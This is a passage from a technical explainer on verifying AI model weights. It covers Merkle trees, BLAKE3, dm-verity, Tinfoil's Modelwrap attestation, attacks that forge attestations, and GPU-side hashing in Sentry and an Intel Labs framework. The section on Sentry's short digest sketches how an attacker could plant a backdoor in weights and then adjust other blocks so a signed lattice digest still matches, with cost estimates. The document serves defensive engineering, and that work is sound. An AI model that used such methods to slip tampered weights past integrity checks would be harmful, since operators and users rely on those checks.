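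The tags 0 and 1 stop an attacker from passing off a parent as a chunk. Without them, P₀ is the hash of 64 bytes, the two leaf digests side by side. An attacker could present those 64 bytes as a chunk, do the same for P₁, and get a two-chunk file with the same root R. The file would be useless as a model, but R would no longer identify a single set of data. With the tags, the input to a chunk's hash always starts with 0 and the input to a pair's hash with 1. Xet gets the same separation by using one fixed key for chunks and another for the nodes above them, and it also includes the size of each child in the parent's hash.

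When a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, one is left without a partner. Some programs pair it with a copy of itself, but then three chunks have the same root as four chunks in which the fourth repeats the third. The developer can avoid this by moving the leftover node up a level unchanged, or by signing the length along with the root.

The tree has 20 levels above its 528,336 leaves, because 19 levels can cover only 2^19 = 524,288. A proof therefore needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The next table shows how these numbers change with chunk size.

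| Chunk size | Chunks in 554 GB | Digest list | Longest inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 541 million | 17.3 GB | 960 bytes |
| 64 KiB | 8.45 million | 271 MB | 768 bytes |
| 1 MiB | 528,336 | 16.9 MB | 640 bytes |
| 1 GiB | 516 | 16.5 KB | 320 bytes |

Smaller chunks make the digest list much longer but the Merkle proof only slightly longer. With larger chunks, the operator must read more data to check a single weight, up to 1 GiB in the last row.

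An operator who checks every chunk gains nothing from the proofs. Separate proofs for every chunk would total about 338 MB, 20 times the size of the flat list. For chunks scattered across the model, separate proofs are the smaller download only if the operator needs fewer than one chunk in 20, so they can suit a checker who picks chunks at random. Neighbouring chunks share most of their siblings, so a machine that loads one continuous stretch of the weights needs at most about 40 digests, or 1,280 bytes, however long the stretch is. Linux's dm-verity uses this kind of tree to check disk blocks as programs read them.

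### Finding a changed chunk and updating the root

When two roots differ, the operator can work down the trees from the top, comparing both children at each level and following the one that doesn't match. Finding a single changed chunk takes 20 steps and about 40 comparisons. The operator can then use the safetensors header to see which tensor the chunk belongs to, and download 1 MiB again instead of 554 GB.

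On one machine, searching the tree is hardly faster than comparing flat lists, because a program can compare two 17 MB lists in a few milliseconds. The tree helps more when the reference is on another machine, because sending 40 digests takes 1,280 bytes and sending the list takes 17 MB. The PyPI page for *merkle-weight-verify*, a Python package by Geoffrey Wang, reports larger savings. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 1 percent of the data changed, finding the changes took 45 milliseconds with the tree and 2.8 seconds without it. The package uses 16 KB chunks and runs in Python, which probably makes the comparison without the tree slower than it needs to be.

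The pattern of changed chunks is also a clue to the cause. One bad chunk suggests a disk error, while changes in every chunk suggest a different version or precision. But an attacker can also change only one chunk, so an operator shouldn't dismiss a small difference as an accident.

Updating the tree starts with the changed chunks and works up to the root. Suppose a 554 GB model has 60 layers of equal size and a developer fine-tunes three adjacent ones. Those layers take up 27.7 GB, or about 26,400 chunks. Rehashing them takes 14 seconds on one core, compared with 277 seconds for the whole model. The developer then recomputes a similar number of parents, which takes almost no time because each is a hash of only 65 bytes, and signs the new root.

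The saving depends on the other 57 layers being exactly the same. Fine-tuning the whole model usually changes every chunk, because a 1 MiB chunk holds 524,288 16-bit weights. Even if only one weight in 100,000 changed, at random positions, about 99.5 percent of chunks would need new digests. The data must also stay at the same offsets in the file, since a longer header would shift everything after it.

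A developer can use this shortcut because they know which layers training didn't change. An operator who receives the new model doesn't know that, so they have to hash the whole model to be sure those layers match.

### BLAKE3, a hash function with a tree inside

BLAKE3 (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) is a cryptographic hash function that builds a Merkle tree internally and returns its root as the digest. A developer can publish one 32-byte value, as with SHA-256, and the operator can still hash a single file on several cores at once.

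BLAKE3 cuts its input into chunks of 1,024 bytes and hashes each chunk in 16 sequential blocks of 64 bytes. It then combines the chunks' 32-byte values in pairs, and each pair fills one more block. The tree therefore adds about one block of work for every 16 blocks of data, or about 6 percent. Separate flags mark parents, the root and the start of each chunk. Each chunk's number also goes into its hash, so identical chunks in different places get different values. At each split, the left side of the tree takes the largest power-of-two number of chunks that leaves at least one for the right, so the input's length determines the tree's shape.

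Even a single core benefits from the tree. Modern processors have vector instructions that apply the same operation to several numbers at once, so one core can hash 4, 8 or 16 chunks side by side. On an Intel Cascade Lake server processor, O'Connor and colleagues measured a peak single-thread rate 12 times that of SHA-256. On their graph, the peak is about 0.55 cycles per byte, or 5.5 GB/s at 3 GHz.

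That comparison overstates BLAKE3's advantage, because Cascade Lake lacks the SHA instructions that made SHA-256 three to six times faster in mcmilk's benchmarks. *BLAKE3 slower than SHA-256 for small inputs*, a post on the Solana blockchain's developer forum, reports 2.8 GB/s for BLAKE3 and 1.3 GB/s for SHA-256 on 8 KiB inputs, a ratio of about two. SHA-256 was faster on inputs up to 2 KiB, which have too few chunks for BLAKE3 to fill the vector instructions. Model weights are far larger than that, so it seems reasonable to expect BLAKE3 to be two to four times as fast as SHA-256 on a processor with SHA instructions.

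O'Connor and colleagues also tested BLAKE3 with up to 48 threads on a 48-core machine. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, then levelled off because memory couldn't supply data any faster. At 5.5 GB/s each, 16 threads would reach nearly 90 GB/s, enough to hash 554 GB in a little over six seconds if all of it were already in memory. Two threads can keep up with a 7 GB/s drive, while SHA-256 needs four cores and a manifest of chunks to do the same.

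The tree also allows inclusion proofs for any part of the file. O'Connor and colleagues give the example of a program that plays a video from an untrusted host and checks each chunk as it arrives. Storing every parent for 554 GB would take about 35 GB, but a developer doesn't have to keep the lower levels. A node above 1,024 chunks covers exactly 1 MiB, so the nodes at that height take up 17 MB, the same as the digests in the earlier example. The programming interface in docs.rs' *blake3 1.8.1* includes functions that compute such nodes separately and merge them into the root.

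SHA-256 is still more widely accepted. It is a US government standard, and hubs such as Hugging Face already display it. Aumasson, Neves and colleagues submitted a BLAKE3 specification, *The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (2024), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, but the draft has expired. BLAKE3 also uses 7 rounds, down from 10 in the function it is based on. Its designers justify the reduction by citing ten years of published attacks, none of which comes close to breaking 7 rounds in practice. Sigstore's tool lists a BLAKE3 library among its dependencies, so developers who sign with OMS may not have to use SHA-256.

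### The "O(1) integrity check"

Wang advertises his package as offering an "O(1) integrity check", meaning one that takes the same time however large the model is. Comparing two roots does take constant time, since each root is 32 bytes whatever the model's size. But the operator must first compute the copy's root, which requires hashing the whole copy.

The performance table on PyPI lists less than a millisecond for comparing the roots of a 70-billion-parameter model and 18 seconds for building the tree. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights come to 140 GB, so the tree was built at 7.8 GB/s, about the speed of SHA-256 on four cores. Someone who has just downloaded the model has to wait the 18 seconds, because the tree must be built before the roots can be compared.

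On the same page, Wang lists a "full re-hash and root check" at 0.1 milliseconds for ResNet18, a small image-recognition model with 11.7 million parameters. The weights come to 47 MB at 4 bytes per parameter, so hashing them in that time would require 470 GB/s, several times the speed of CPU memory. Building the Merkle tree for the same weights took 34 milliseconds. The 0.1-millisecond check must therefore reuse digests that the program had already computed, so it would miss any change to the weights since then.

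Comparing two Merkle roots takes constant time, which is useful when both roots are already trustworthy. A developer can use the roots to check whether two releases are identical, and an operator with twenty replicas can check that they all match, provided each replica has recently computed its root from the weights it holds.

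## Checking each block as it is read from disk

Comparing root digests before starting the loader still leaves a time-of-check gap, because the data can change between the check and the read. Linux can instead check the data as the loader reads it. Programs read from disk through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel feature called dm-verity checks each block against a trusted root digest before the program receives it.

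### From a root digest to a failed read

The operator prepares the disk with veritysetup, which divides it into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, builds a Merkle tree over them and prints the root digest. The tree can be stored on the same disk as the data, and neither needs protection because the kernel checks both. The root digest must be protected, however, because nothing else verifies it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page.

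The tree is much wider than a binary one because each 4,096-byte block holds 128 SHA-256 digests of 32 bytes each. The tool hashes every data block, packs the digests 128 to a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats the process until one block is left. The digest of that last block is the root.

When a program asks for data, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It fetches the data block and hashes it.
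2. It compares the result with the digest in the tree block above. If it hasn't checked that tree block yet, it checks it against the next level up, and so on to the root digest.
3. If everything matches, the program gets the data. If anything differs, the read fails with an error and the program never receives the block.

The program needs no changes, because a verified disk looks like any other read-only disk. For 554 GB of weights, the tree has four levels:

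| Level | 4 KB blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 135,253,907 | 554 GB |
| 1 | 1,056,672 | 4.33 GB |
| 2 | 8,256 | 33.8 MB |
| 3 | 65 | 266 KB |
| 4 | 1 | 4 KB |

Each level is 1/128 the size of the one below, so the tree adds 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127 of the data, or about 0.8 percent. Four levels can cover 128⁴ blocks, which is 1.1 TB. Ergo's 2.22 TB version would need a fifth level.

Most checks stop at the first level of the tree. Each tree block covers 128 data blocks, so a loader that reads straight through a file needs a new tree block only once every 512 KB. The three levels above it take up 34 MB and can easily stay in memory.

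A few settings weaken the protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still returns it. With `check_at_most_once`, it verifies each data block only the first time it reads it from the disk, so it catches changes made while the machine was off but can miss changes made after that first read. Anyone auditing a server therefore has to check the settings as well as the root digest.

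### Whole disks and single files

dm-verity needs a disk or partition of its own that nobody writes to. A related feature, fs-verity, protects individual files on an ordinary disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, a program asks the filesystem to build a Merkle tree for a file, the file becomes read-only, and the kernel verifies all reads from it after that. The ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems support this.

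fs-verity is more convenient for a server that keeps many models on one disk and regularly adds or deletes some. But each digest covers only one file's contents and not its name, and an attacker who can delete a protected file could put an unprotected one in its place. Some trusted program has to ask the kernel for each file's digest and compare it with a signed manifest before the loader starts. With dm-verity, one root covers the whole disk, including file names, folders, the configuration file and the tokenizer.

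### Changes after the read

dm-verity closes the gap between checking the files and loading them, because there is only one read and the kernel hashes the same copy that it gives to the loader.

The protection ends once the data is in memory. The kernel checks a block when reading it from disk into the page cache, where Linux keeps recently read data, but doesn't check it again when a program reads it from there. The loader then copies the weights to the GPU, where a memory fault or an attacker could change them without triggering another check.

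dm-verity also doesn't suit systems that load weights with GPUDirect, which bypasses the CPU.

A bigger problem for customers is that the server's administrator chooses the root digest and can restart the server with a different one, or without dm-verity. Operators checking their own servers may accept that, but customers of a hosting company need evidence that the server started with the right digest and with dm-verity enabled.

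### How Modelwrap binds weights to a server

Tinfoil, a company that serves open models, tries to provide this evidence with a tool called Modelwrap. The company runs models in confidential virtual machines, which use processor features such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to encrypt their memory and keep the host from reading or changing it. At startup, the hardware takes digests of the initial software, known as measurements, and signs a report containing them.

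This attestation doesn't normally cover the weights, because the machine reads them from disk after it has started. Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, a post from February that it updated in June, describes how it gets around this:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at one exact revision and checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums. It arranges them in a standard way so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result.
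2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image and runs veritysetup to compute the root digest.
3. Tinfoil puts the root digest on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware measures this line along with the software.
4. vLLM loads the weights, and dm-verity checks every block against the root digest.
5. The customer's software checks the signed report and compares its root digest with the published one. Tinfoil says clients can do this on each request.

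The report describes the machine's state at startup, but that state includes both the root digest and the code that enforces it. If the code works, any data the machine later reads from that disk must match the digest. Tinfoil says it chose this over checking a signature after download because the data could change between that check and when the machine uses it.

Customers can check Tinfoil's published digest themselves. Modelwrap is open source, so they can download the same model revision and compute the root. This check links the server only to what Hugging Face hosted, so a signature from the developer is still useful.

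For a private model, the owner builds the image and publishes only the root digest. Customers can then tell that they are getting the same model each time, though they can't tell what it is. The owner can also encrypt the image and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil.

Customers should compare the report with the current root digest and reject old reports. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026) points out that an attacker who restores an old copy of a model may bring back a backdoor the developer has since removed.

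The root digest also doesn't cover how the server runs the weights. vLLM can convert them to a lower precision as it loads them, so a server could read Ergo's BF16 files, pass every check, and answer with an 8-bit model. An operator can also use a launch setting to shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. To rule out such changes, the customer has to know that the measurements cover the serving software and its launch settings, and that someone has reviewed both. The review should also confirm that the software loads its weights only from the verified disk.

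Tinfoil wrote that it had seen no other inference provider offer such a strong guarantee. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a similar system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each step runs in a confidential virtual machine that produces a signed record with digests of its inputs and outputs, including the model. If someone alters the weights between two steps, the first step's output digest won't match the second step's input digest, and an auditor can see the mismatch. The system uses dm-verity to protect the training data and the code.

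### What verified reads cost

Tinfoil measured a storage overhead of about 0.8 percent, in line with the 1/127 calculated above. Building the image took 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB, the size used in the earlier examples) and 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB), or roughly 0.7 GB/s in both cases. Tinfoil has to build the image once per version, and so does any customer who wants to reproduce the digest.

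The slowdown at startup matters more. Tinfoil reports that verification makes loading from a fast NVMe drive take about 80 percent longer when none of the data is already in memory. In the example with a 7 GB/s drive, that would raise the loading time from 79 seconds to 142, still well below the 356 seconds with a separate check on one core.

Independent tests found larger slowdowns. Sommer and colleagues measured reads with and without dm-verity in an ordinary virtual machine and a confidential one. *ExclaveFL* tested a disk on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

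| Test | Without dm-verity | With dm-verity | Read time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil, fast NVMe drive | – | – | 1.8× |
| Sommer and colleagues, ordinary VM | 13.41 GB/s | 3.42 GB/s | 3.9× |
| Sommer and colleagues, confidential VM | 6.56 GB/s | 2.53 GB/s | 2.6× |
| *ExclaveFL*, confidential VM on Azure | up to 0.2 GB/s | 62% lower | 2.6× |

In the Munich results, dm-verity seems to have limited reads to around 3 GB/s, so the slowdown is greater on faster drives. With limits of 2.53 and 3.42 GB/s, drives that read at 4.6 and 6.2 GB/s respectively would show Tinfoil's 80 percent slowdown, so the results don't necessarily conflict. At the rates for the confidential machine, loading 554 GB would take 219 seconds with dm-verity and 84 without.

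The Azure result is harder to explain, because hashing speed alone can't have caused the loss. The disk could deliver at most 200 MB/s, and the same researchers hashed 1 GB with SHA-256 in 687 milliseconds, about seven times as fast. Part of the loss probably comes from waiting for tree blocks. The test also compared an ordinary virtual machine with a confidential one, so the result includes the slowdown from confidential computing itself. A disk can't write directly into a confidential machine's protected memory, so it writes to an unprotected area and the machine copies the data from there.

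Tinfoil plans to use a kernel patch in Linux 6.19 that it says speeds up these reads by roughly 35 percent, a figure from Biggers (2025), *dm-verity*. A core hashing one block spends some of its time waiting for the result of the previous step. The patch makes the core alternate between two blocks, so it can work on one while waiting on the other. Biggers wrote that this nearly doubles the hashing rate on some processors, but that the overall gain of 35 percent is "hard to measure as it jumps around a lot". If Tinfoil got the full gain, verified loading would take about a third longer than unverified loading, instead of 80 percent longer. Sommer and colleagues tested on Linux 6.17, so their figures don't reflect the patch.

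CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues built, uses a different design to reach much higher speeds. With a single core, it reads large files at 81 to 99 percent of the drive's full speed. It checks each part of the data while the next is still arriving; without this overlap, their test took 70 to 76 percent longer. It also replaces SHA-256, which ran at about 1 GB/s per core on their machines, with a cipher that ran at 26 GB/s. But the cipher needs a secret key, so outsiders can't recompute its results from public weights as they can with a dm-verity root.

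### What the customer has to trust

With attestation, customers no longer have to trust the host's own report about the weights, but they do have to trust several other parties. The first is the processor maker, because it designed the hardware that isolates the machine and every report is authenticated using its keys.

The next layer is the firmware, which runs before the kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares how the big cloud providers handle it. The post notes that Google signs measurements of its firmware but hasn't published the source code, so customers can confirm that they have Google's firmware without knowing what it does. On Azure, Microsoft has published the source code of the layer beneath the customer's system, but customers can't confirm that the running version was built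 from it.

The kernel and the serving software are easier to inspect when they are open source. A matching measurement shows only that the machine started with a particular version, and a bug in that version could still let an attacker in.

The link to the GPU must also be secure, or the host could alter the weights after dm-verity has checked them. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential-computing mode for this purpose. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a virtual machine verify a device and encrypt the traffic between them, but Sommer and colleagues say that hardware supporting it isn't yet widely available.

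### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign attestations. The attack, TEE.fail, works on recent Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers obtained keys even from fully updated machines and used them to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protections too. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before, worked on servers with an older type of memory.

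A host with a stolen key could sign a report that lists the correct root digest while running any weights on an unprotected machine, and the customer's comparison would still succeed.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to treat this as a flaw in its product. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the research doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated scope, however. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 as an extra layer of defence against a firmware flaw that also required physical access.

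Leaving out physical attacks makes sense if the threat is a remote hacker, but less so if the customer suspects the host, which can open its own servers. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM researchers named rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement among the likely attackers. Attestation is therefore better evidence about a provider that rents machines in someone else's guarded data centre than about one that owns its hardware.

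Some attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware described a flaw in AMD systems that lets a malicious cloud host use only the motherboard firmware to read a confidential machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attack, unlike the physical ones. Makers can usually fix such flaws with updates.

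Knowing where a machine is would help customers, but an ordinary attestation doesn't include its location. The engineer at Ritual wrote that he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Azure and AWS do sign for their own machines. Intel has published a scheme that would let any data-centre operator do the same for the processors it controls, though the tools weren't available when the engineer wrote.

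## Hashing weights in GPU memory

File hashes and dm-verity both check the weights before they cross the PCIe link into GPU memory, so neither verifies the copy used for inference.

Spoczynski and Melara list several ways for an attacker to alter the copy of the weights in GPU memory, such as changing data as it crosses the link to the GPU, exploiting a software bug to overwrite GPU memory, or attaching a malicious device that can write to memory directly. A bug in the loader could also corrupt the copy by accident.

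GPUDirect Storage can send weights from the drive straight to the GPU, without leaving a copy in CPU memory to check. To hash them on the CPU, an operator has to read the files a second time, and a compromised storage server could return different bytes for each read. Hashing the weights in GPU memory avoids this problem because the GPU then computes with the same bytes it hashed.

### How Sentry divides the work

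A GPU has thousands of small processors, each much slower than a CPU core, so it would run a single SHA-256 chain over a whole model very slowly. Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for NVIDIA GPUs, uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to one thread, which hashes it and writes the digest to a buffer. GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB in their tests, has about a million blocks.

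A second routine combines the digests. It runs in groups of up to 512 threads, and each thread hashes two neighbouring digests into one. Half the threads then hash the results in pairs, then a quarter, and so on until the group has reduced up to 1,024 digests to one. A million digests become about a thousand after one pass and one or two after the next. Each group keeps its intermediate digests in a small, fast memory that its threads share, and writes only the final digest to the GPU's main memory.

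Hashing GPT2-XL's weights with ordinary SHA-256 takes 8.6 billion sequential rounds. With the hash tree, the longest sequence is about 11,000 rounds, made up of 8,192 for a block and 128 for each of the about 20 levels above it.

PyTorch makes hashing harder because it scatters a model's tensors across GPU memory. Each tensor occupies one continuous stretch, but the next may be elsewhere. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of handling this.

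The coalesced version copies all the tensors into one contiguous block of memory and hashes that block. It is simple, but it needs as much free memory as the model occupies. The per-layer version builds a separate hash tree for each tensor and combines the roots, so it also produces a digest for each tensor. It is slow for models with many small tensors. ResNet152, an image-recognition model, took longer to hash than VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many parameters but far fewer tensors.

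The in-place version gives the threads a lookup table with the address and size of every tensor. Each thread uses the table to find its block and reads it in place. The last block of a tensor is usually shorter than 8,192 bytes, so the thread reading it stops at the end of the tensor.

| Model | Tensors | Size | Extra memory, coalesced | Extra memory, per-layer | Extra memory, in-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
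| ResNet152 | 932 | 270 MB | 270 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| VGG19 | 38 | 1,077 MB | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| GPT2-XL | 581 | 8,623 MB | 8,623 MB | 54 MB | 54 MB |

The difference matters more for a large model. If an operator divides 554 GB of weights among eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, every GPU holds about 69 GB and has 11 GB left. That is too little for the coalesced version to run, but the in-place version needs only about 270 MB for its SHA-256 digests.

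The developer runs the same routines to produce the reference digest, which Sentry places in a Sigstore payload and signs on the GPU. Signing a single digest takes about 9 milliseconds. Signing on the GPU also requires copying the developer's private key into GPU memory. This seems an unnecessary risk, since the CPU could sign a 32-byte digest while the key stays somewhere more protected.

An operator can't compare Sentry's digest with the SHA-256 digest on a Hugging Face page, because hashing the same data through a tree gives a different value. But Sentry's digest doesn't depend on the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four NVIDIA GPU models, and a CPU can compute them too. Sentry covers only the tensors, so the operator has to check the configuration file and tokenizer separately. These files are small enough for a CPU to hash almost instantly.

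### How much of the speedup comes from the GPU

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the in-place tree was the fastest version in most tests. It ran 11 times as fast as the CPU baseline for GPT2 with SHA-256 and 269 times as fast for GPT2-XL with SHA3. The speedups with SHA-256 were much smaller, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across the three versions, because the CPU's SHA instructions speed up the baseline.

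The baseline hashes the whole model in one chain on one CPU core, as Sigstore did at the time. The comparison therefore changes both the processor, from CPU to GPU, and the hash structure, from a chain to a tree. A CPU can also use a tree, and the test machine had 64 cores, nearly all idle during the baseline.

A rough calculation suggests that the tree could account for the 30-fold speedup with SHA-256, because the machine's own CPU could probably have matched the GPU by hashing blocks on every core. One core of the same generation hashes SHA-256 at about 2.28 GB/s, so a 30-fold speedup means about 68 GB/s. The 64-core AMD processors on OpenBenchmarking.org average 75 to 108 GB/s, although they are one generation newer. The tree can't account for all of the 269-fold gain with SHA3, because even with perfect use of 64 cores, the GPU would still be about four times faster.

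Gan and Ghodsi also ran the SHA-256 tree on an A100, a data-centre GPU with faster memory, where it was 52 times as fast as the baseline on GPT2-XL. That would be nearly 120 GB/s.

The stronger argument for using the GPU is that the weights are already there. Eight GPUs, each hashing its own portion at 68 GB/s, could hash the 554 GB model in about one second. Reading the files again from a 7 GB/s drive would take 79 seconds and would not check the copy in use. An operator could therefore check a running server every hour using very little GPU time.

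That one second is an estimate. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, fits on a single GPU. Gan and Ghodsi also ran GPUDirect Storage only in its compatibility mode, which still passes data through CPU memory, so they haven't tested the direct path, one of their main reasons for hashing on the GPU.

### Lattice hashing

Sentry can also combine the block hashes by adding them, a method called lattice hashing that was developed to solve a problem with databases. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* describes a system in which a central machine sends configuration changes to a huge number of others, which pass them on. After every change, each machine must confirm that its database is still correct without rehashing all of it.

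The method hashes each block together with its position and treats the result as a row of 16-bit numbers, called components. It then adds the rows one component at a time and drops anything above 16 bits, which means subtracting 65,536 whenever a total reaches that number:

D = h(1 ‖ c₁) + h(2 ‖ c₂) + … + h(k ‖ cₖ), with each component modulo 2^16

Here is an example with three blocks and only three components. The hash values are made up.

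| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(1 ‖ c₁) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 333 |
| h(2 ‖ c₂) | 10,000 | 64,000 | 5,000 |
| h(3 ‖ c₃) | 2,500 | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Digest D | 6,964 | 2,664 | 45,333 |

The first column adds up to 72,500, and 72,500 − 65,536 = 6,964. Suppose a developer replaces the second block with one that hashes to (500, 1,000, 20,000). The developer subtracts the old row from D and adds the new one. In the first column, 6,964 − 10,000 + 500 = −2,536, which becomes 63,000 after adding 65,536. The full digest is now (63,000, 5,200, 60,333), the same result as adding the three current rows from scratch.

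Each hash has to include the block's position because addition ignores order. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the total. Repeated blocks would also be a problem. According to the documentation of *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, a Rust implementation, adding the same input 2^16 times returns every component to its starting value. Without positions, 512 MiB of identical 8,192-byte blocks would therefore contribute nothing to the digest.

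Gan and Ghodsi write that Sentry puts each block's index in front of the block. But their pseudocode for the per-layer version uses the layer number, which is the same for every block in the layer. As written, that code would miss a swap of two blocks within one matrix. This may only be a notation error, but anyone implementing the method should use a different index for every block.

Ignoring order does help on a GPU, because a running total can add each digest as soon as it is ready, while a Merkle tree must wait for both digests in a pair. Sentry's per-layer version ran 5 to 41 percent faster when it started with the smallest tensors and added their digests while still hashing the larger ones. The method also suits training data, which programs usually shuffle before use.

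Homomorphic hashing is less useful for updating a model's digest than for updating a database's. Facebook objects to Merkle trees because anyone updating the root has to keep the entire tree in memory. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024), a design for the Solana blockchain, rejects them because its digest has to cover billions of accounts and change with every new block of transactions. But the digests for a 554 GB model take up only 17 MB with 1 MiB chunks, and a developer may update the model once a month.

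Subtraction also requires the old block's hash. In the earlier example of fine-tuning three of 60 layers, a developer who hasn't saved the old hashes must hash 27.7 GB of old weights as well as 27.7 GB of new ones, twice as much as with a saved tree. A lattice digest also can't be used to find which block changed or to prove that one block belongs to the model. Prumo and colleagues list the lack of such proofs as the design's drawback.

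### Sentry's digest is too short

Facebook's (now Meta's) version has 1,024 components, which makes the digest 2,048 bytes long. Meta (2025) says in its code that this size gives "over 200 bits of security", meaning that an attack would take more than 2^200 steps. Prumo and colleagues claim 128 bits for the same size. Gan and Ghodsi say they follow Meta's code but use a 64-byte digest, which has only 32 components. Meta's code does not compile with fewer than 1,000.

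A 64-byte digest is too short if it is computed as a sum, even though its 512 bits are twice as many as SHA-256's, because an attacker can work on a sum piece by piece. Suppose the attacker plants a backdoor in a few blocks, which changes the total by a known amount. They then need to adjust other blocks to restore the total. For each of those blocks, they prepare millions of variants by flipping the lowest bit of a few weights, which hardly affects the model. They then need to pick one variant of each block so that the total matches the signed digest.

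Trying combinations at random would take far too long, but the attacker can use a well-known shortcut. They pair up the blocks and keep only the combinations that are correct in the first few bits. They then pair up those combinations, keep the ones that are also correct in the next few bits, and repeat until all 512 bits are correct. Having more adjustable blocks allows more rounds of pairing, so each round has to fix fewer bits. With 2^t adjustable blocks and an n-bit digest, the attack takes about 2^(t + n/(t+1)) hashes.

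| Blocks the attacker adjusts | Weights in those blocks | Hashes needed for a 512-bit digest |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 MB | 2^71 |
| 1,024 | 8.4 MB | 2^57 |
| 524,288 | 4.3 GB | 2^45 |

The last row uses about half the blocks in GPT2-XL, and its exact figure is 2^44.6, or 27 trillion hashes. At 68 GB/s, one GPU would need about 37 days to hash that many 8,192-byte blocks. An attacker could finish the hashing in a day or two by varying only the weights near the end of each block and reusing the work on the rest, but would also need time to sort and match the results. Against a 2,048-byte digest, the same attack with the same number of blocks would take more than 2^800 hashes.

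The 64-byte version protects against accidents but not against a capable attacker. If the developer also signs a lattice digest for each tensor, the attacker has to make the total match the signed digest within every tensor they alter. The average tensor in GPT2-XL has about 1,800 blocks, so this raises the work required to around 2^57 per tensor, still far short of 2^128. Sentry's Merkle trees don't have this weakness, because they hash digests together instead of adding them.

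Using the full 1,024 components would fix the problem, but hashing would take roughly 50 percent longer. The underlying function, BLAKE2b, takes 64 steps to read an 8,192-byte block and would need about 32 more to produce 2,048 bytes of output. The routine would also have to add each block's result to a running total immediately, because storing all the results first would take up a quarter of the model's size, or 17 GB on a GPU holding 69 GB of weights.

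### The Intel Labs framework

Spoczynski and Melara published a proposal with broader aims than Sentry's in the same month, October 2025. They wrote their hashing routines in SYCL, a programming standard meant to work on GPUs from different makers, and optimised them for Intel's. They also plan for models that don't fit on one GPU and for thousands of model variants that share layers.

When a model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU hashes the portion it holds, and the GPUs combine their digests into one root. This design is sensible because each GPU checks the weights it will use. When a model is larger than the GPU's memory, the framework loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and moves on to the next. The weights are no longer on the GPU by the time the root is ready, so the server has to load them again to use them. This reopens the time-of-check gap that the framework is supposed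 to close.

The paper claims large speed gains but gives no measurements to support them. Its "Performance Results" section is empty. According to a later section on "empirical" scaling, time grows in proportion to model size and throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, but that section gives no running times and doesn't name the hardware.

Spoczynski and Melara say verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean a rate of more than 1,000 GB/s. By comparison, Sentry's estimated rate of 68 GB/s is about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, and a PCIe 5.0 link takes 16 milliseconds just to transfer a gigabyte.

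The claim seems to rest on the assumption that memory bandwidth limits hashing on a GPU. Its count of about 64 operations for each 64-byte block of SHA-256 is too low, because 64 is the number of rounds and each round takes a couple of dozen operations. At the estimated rate, Sentry used only about 9 percent of its GPU's memory bandwidth, so the arithmetic was probably the limit.

Besides reading the file twice, the example code falls short of the design in three ways. It records the result as verified without comparing the digest with a reference. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies the signers' keys, so without them any file passes. It loads the model into CPU memory instead of the GPU that did the hashing. The listing is abridged, and a finished product might work differently.

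The framework's other main goal is hardware proof that the check ran. This depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a confidential virtual machine to a GPU, which the paper lists as a future capability. Until it is available, whoever controls the server can fake a GPU check's result as easily as a CPU check's.

Spoczynski and Melara make a good case for repeating the check while a model runs. One of their sample commands repeats it every 30 seconds. At Sentry's estimated speed, a GPU holding 69 GB would then spend about 3 percent of its time on the check. The interruptions might affect a service, so a longer interval could make more sense.

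### Why loaded weights may not match the file

Sentry can compare digests because the developer and the operator both load the model into PyTorch in the same form. Many servers hold the weights in a different form from the one the developer published, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from those in the file even when nothing has gone wrong.

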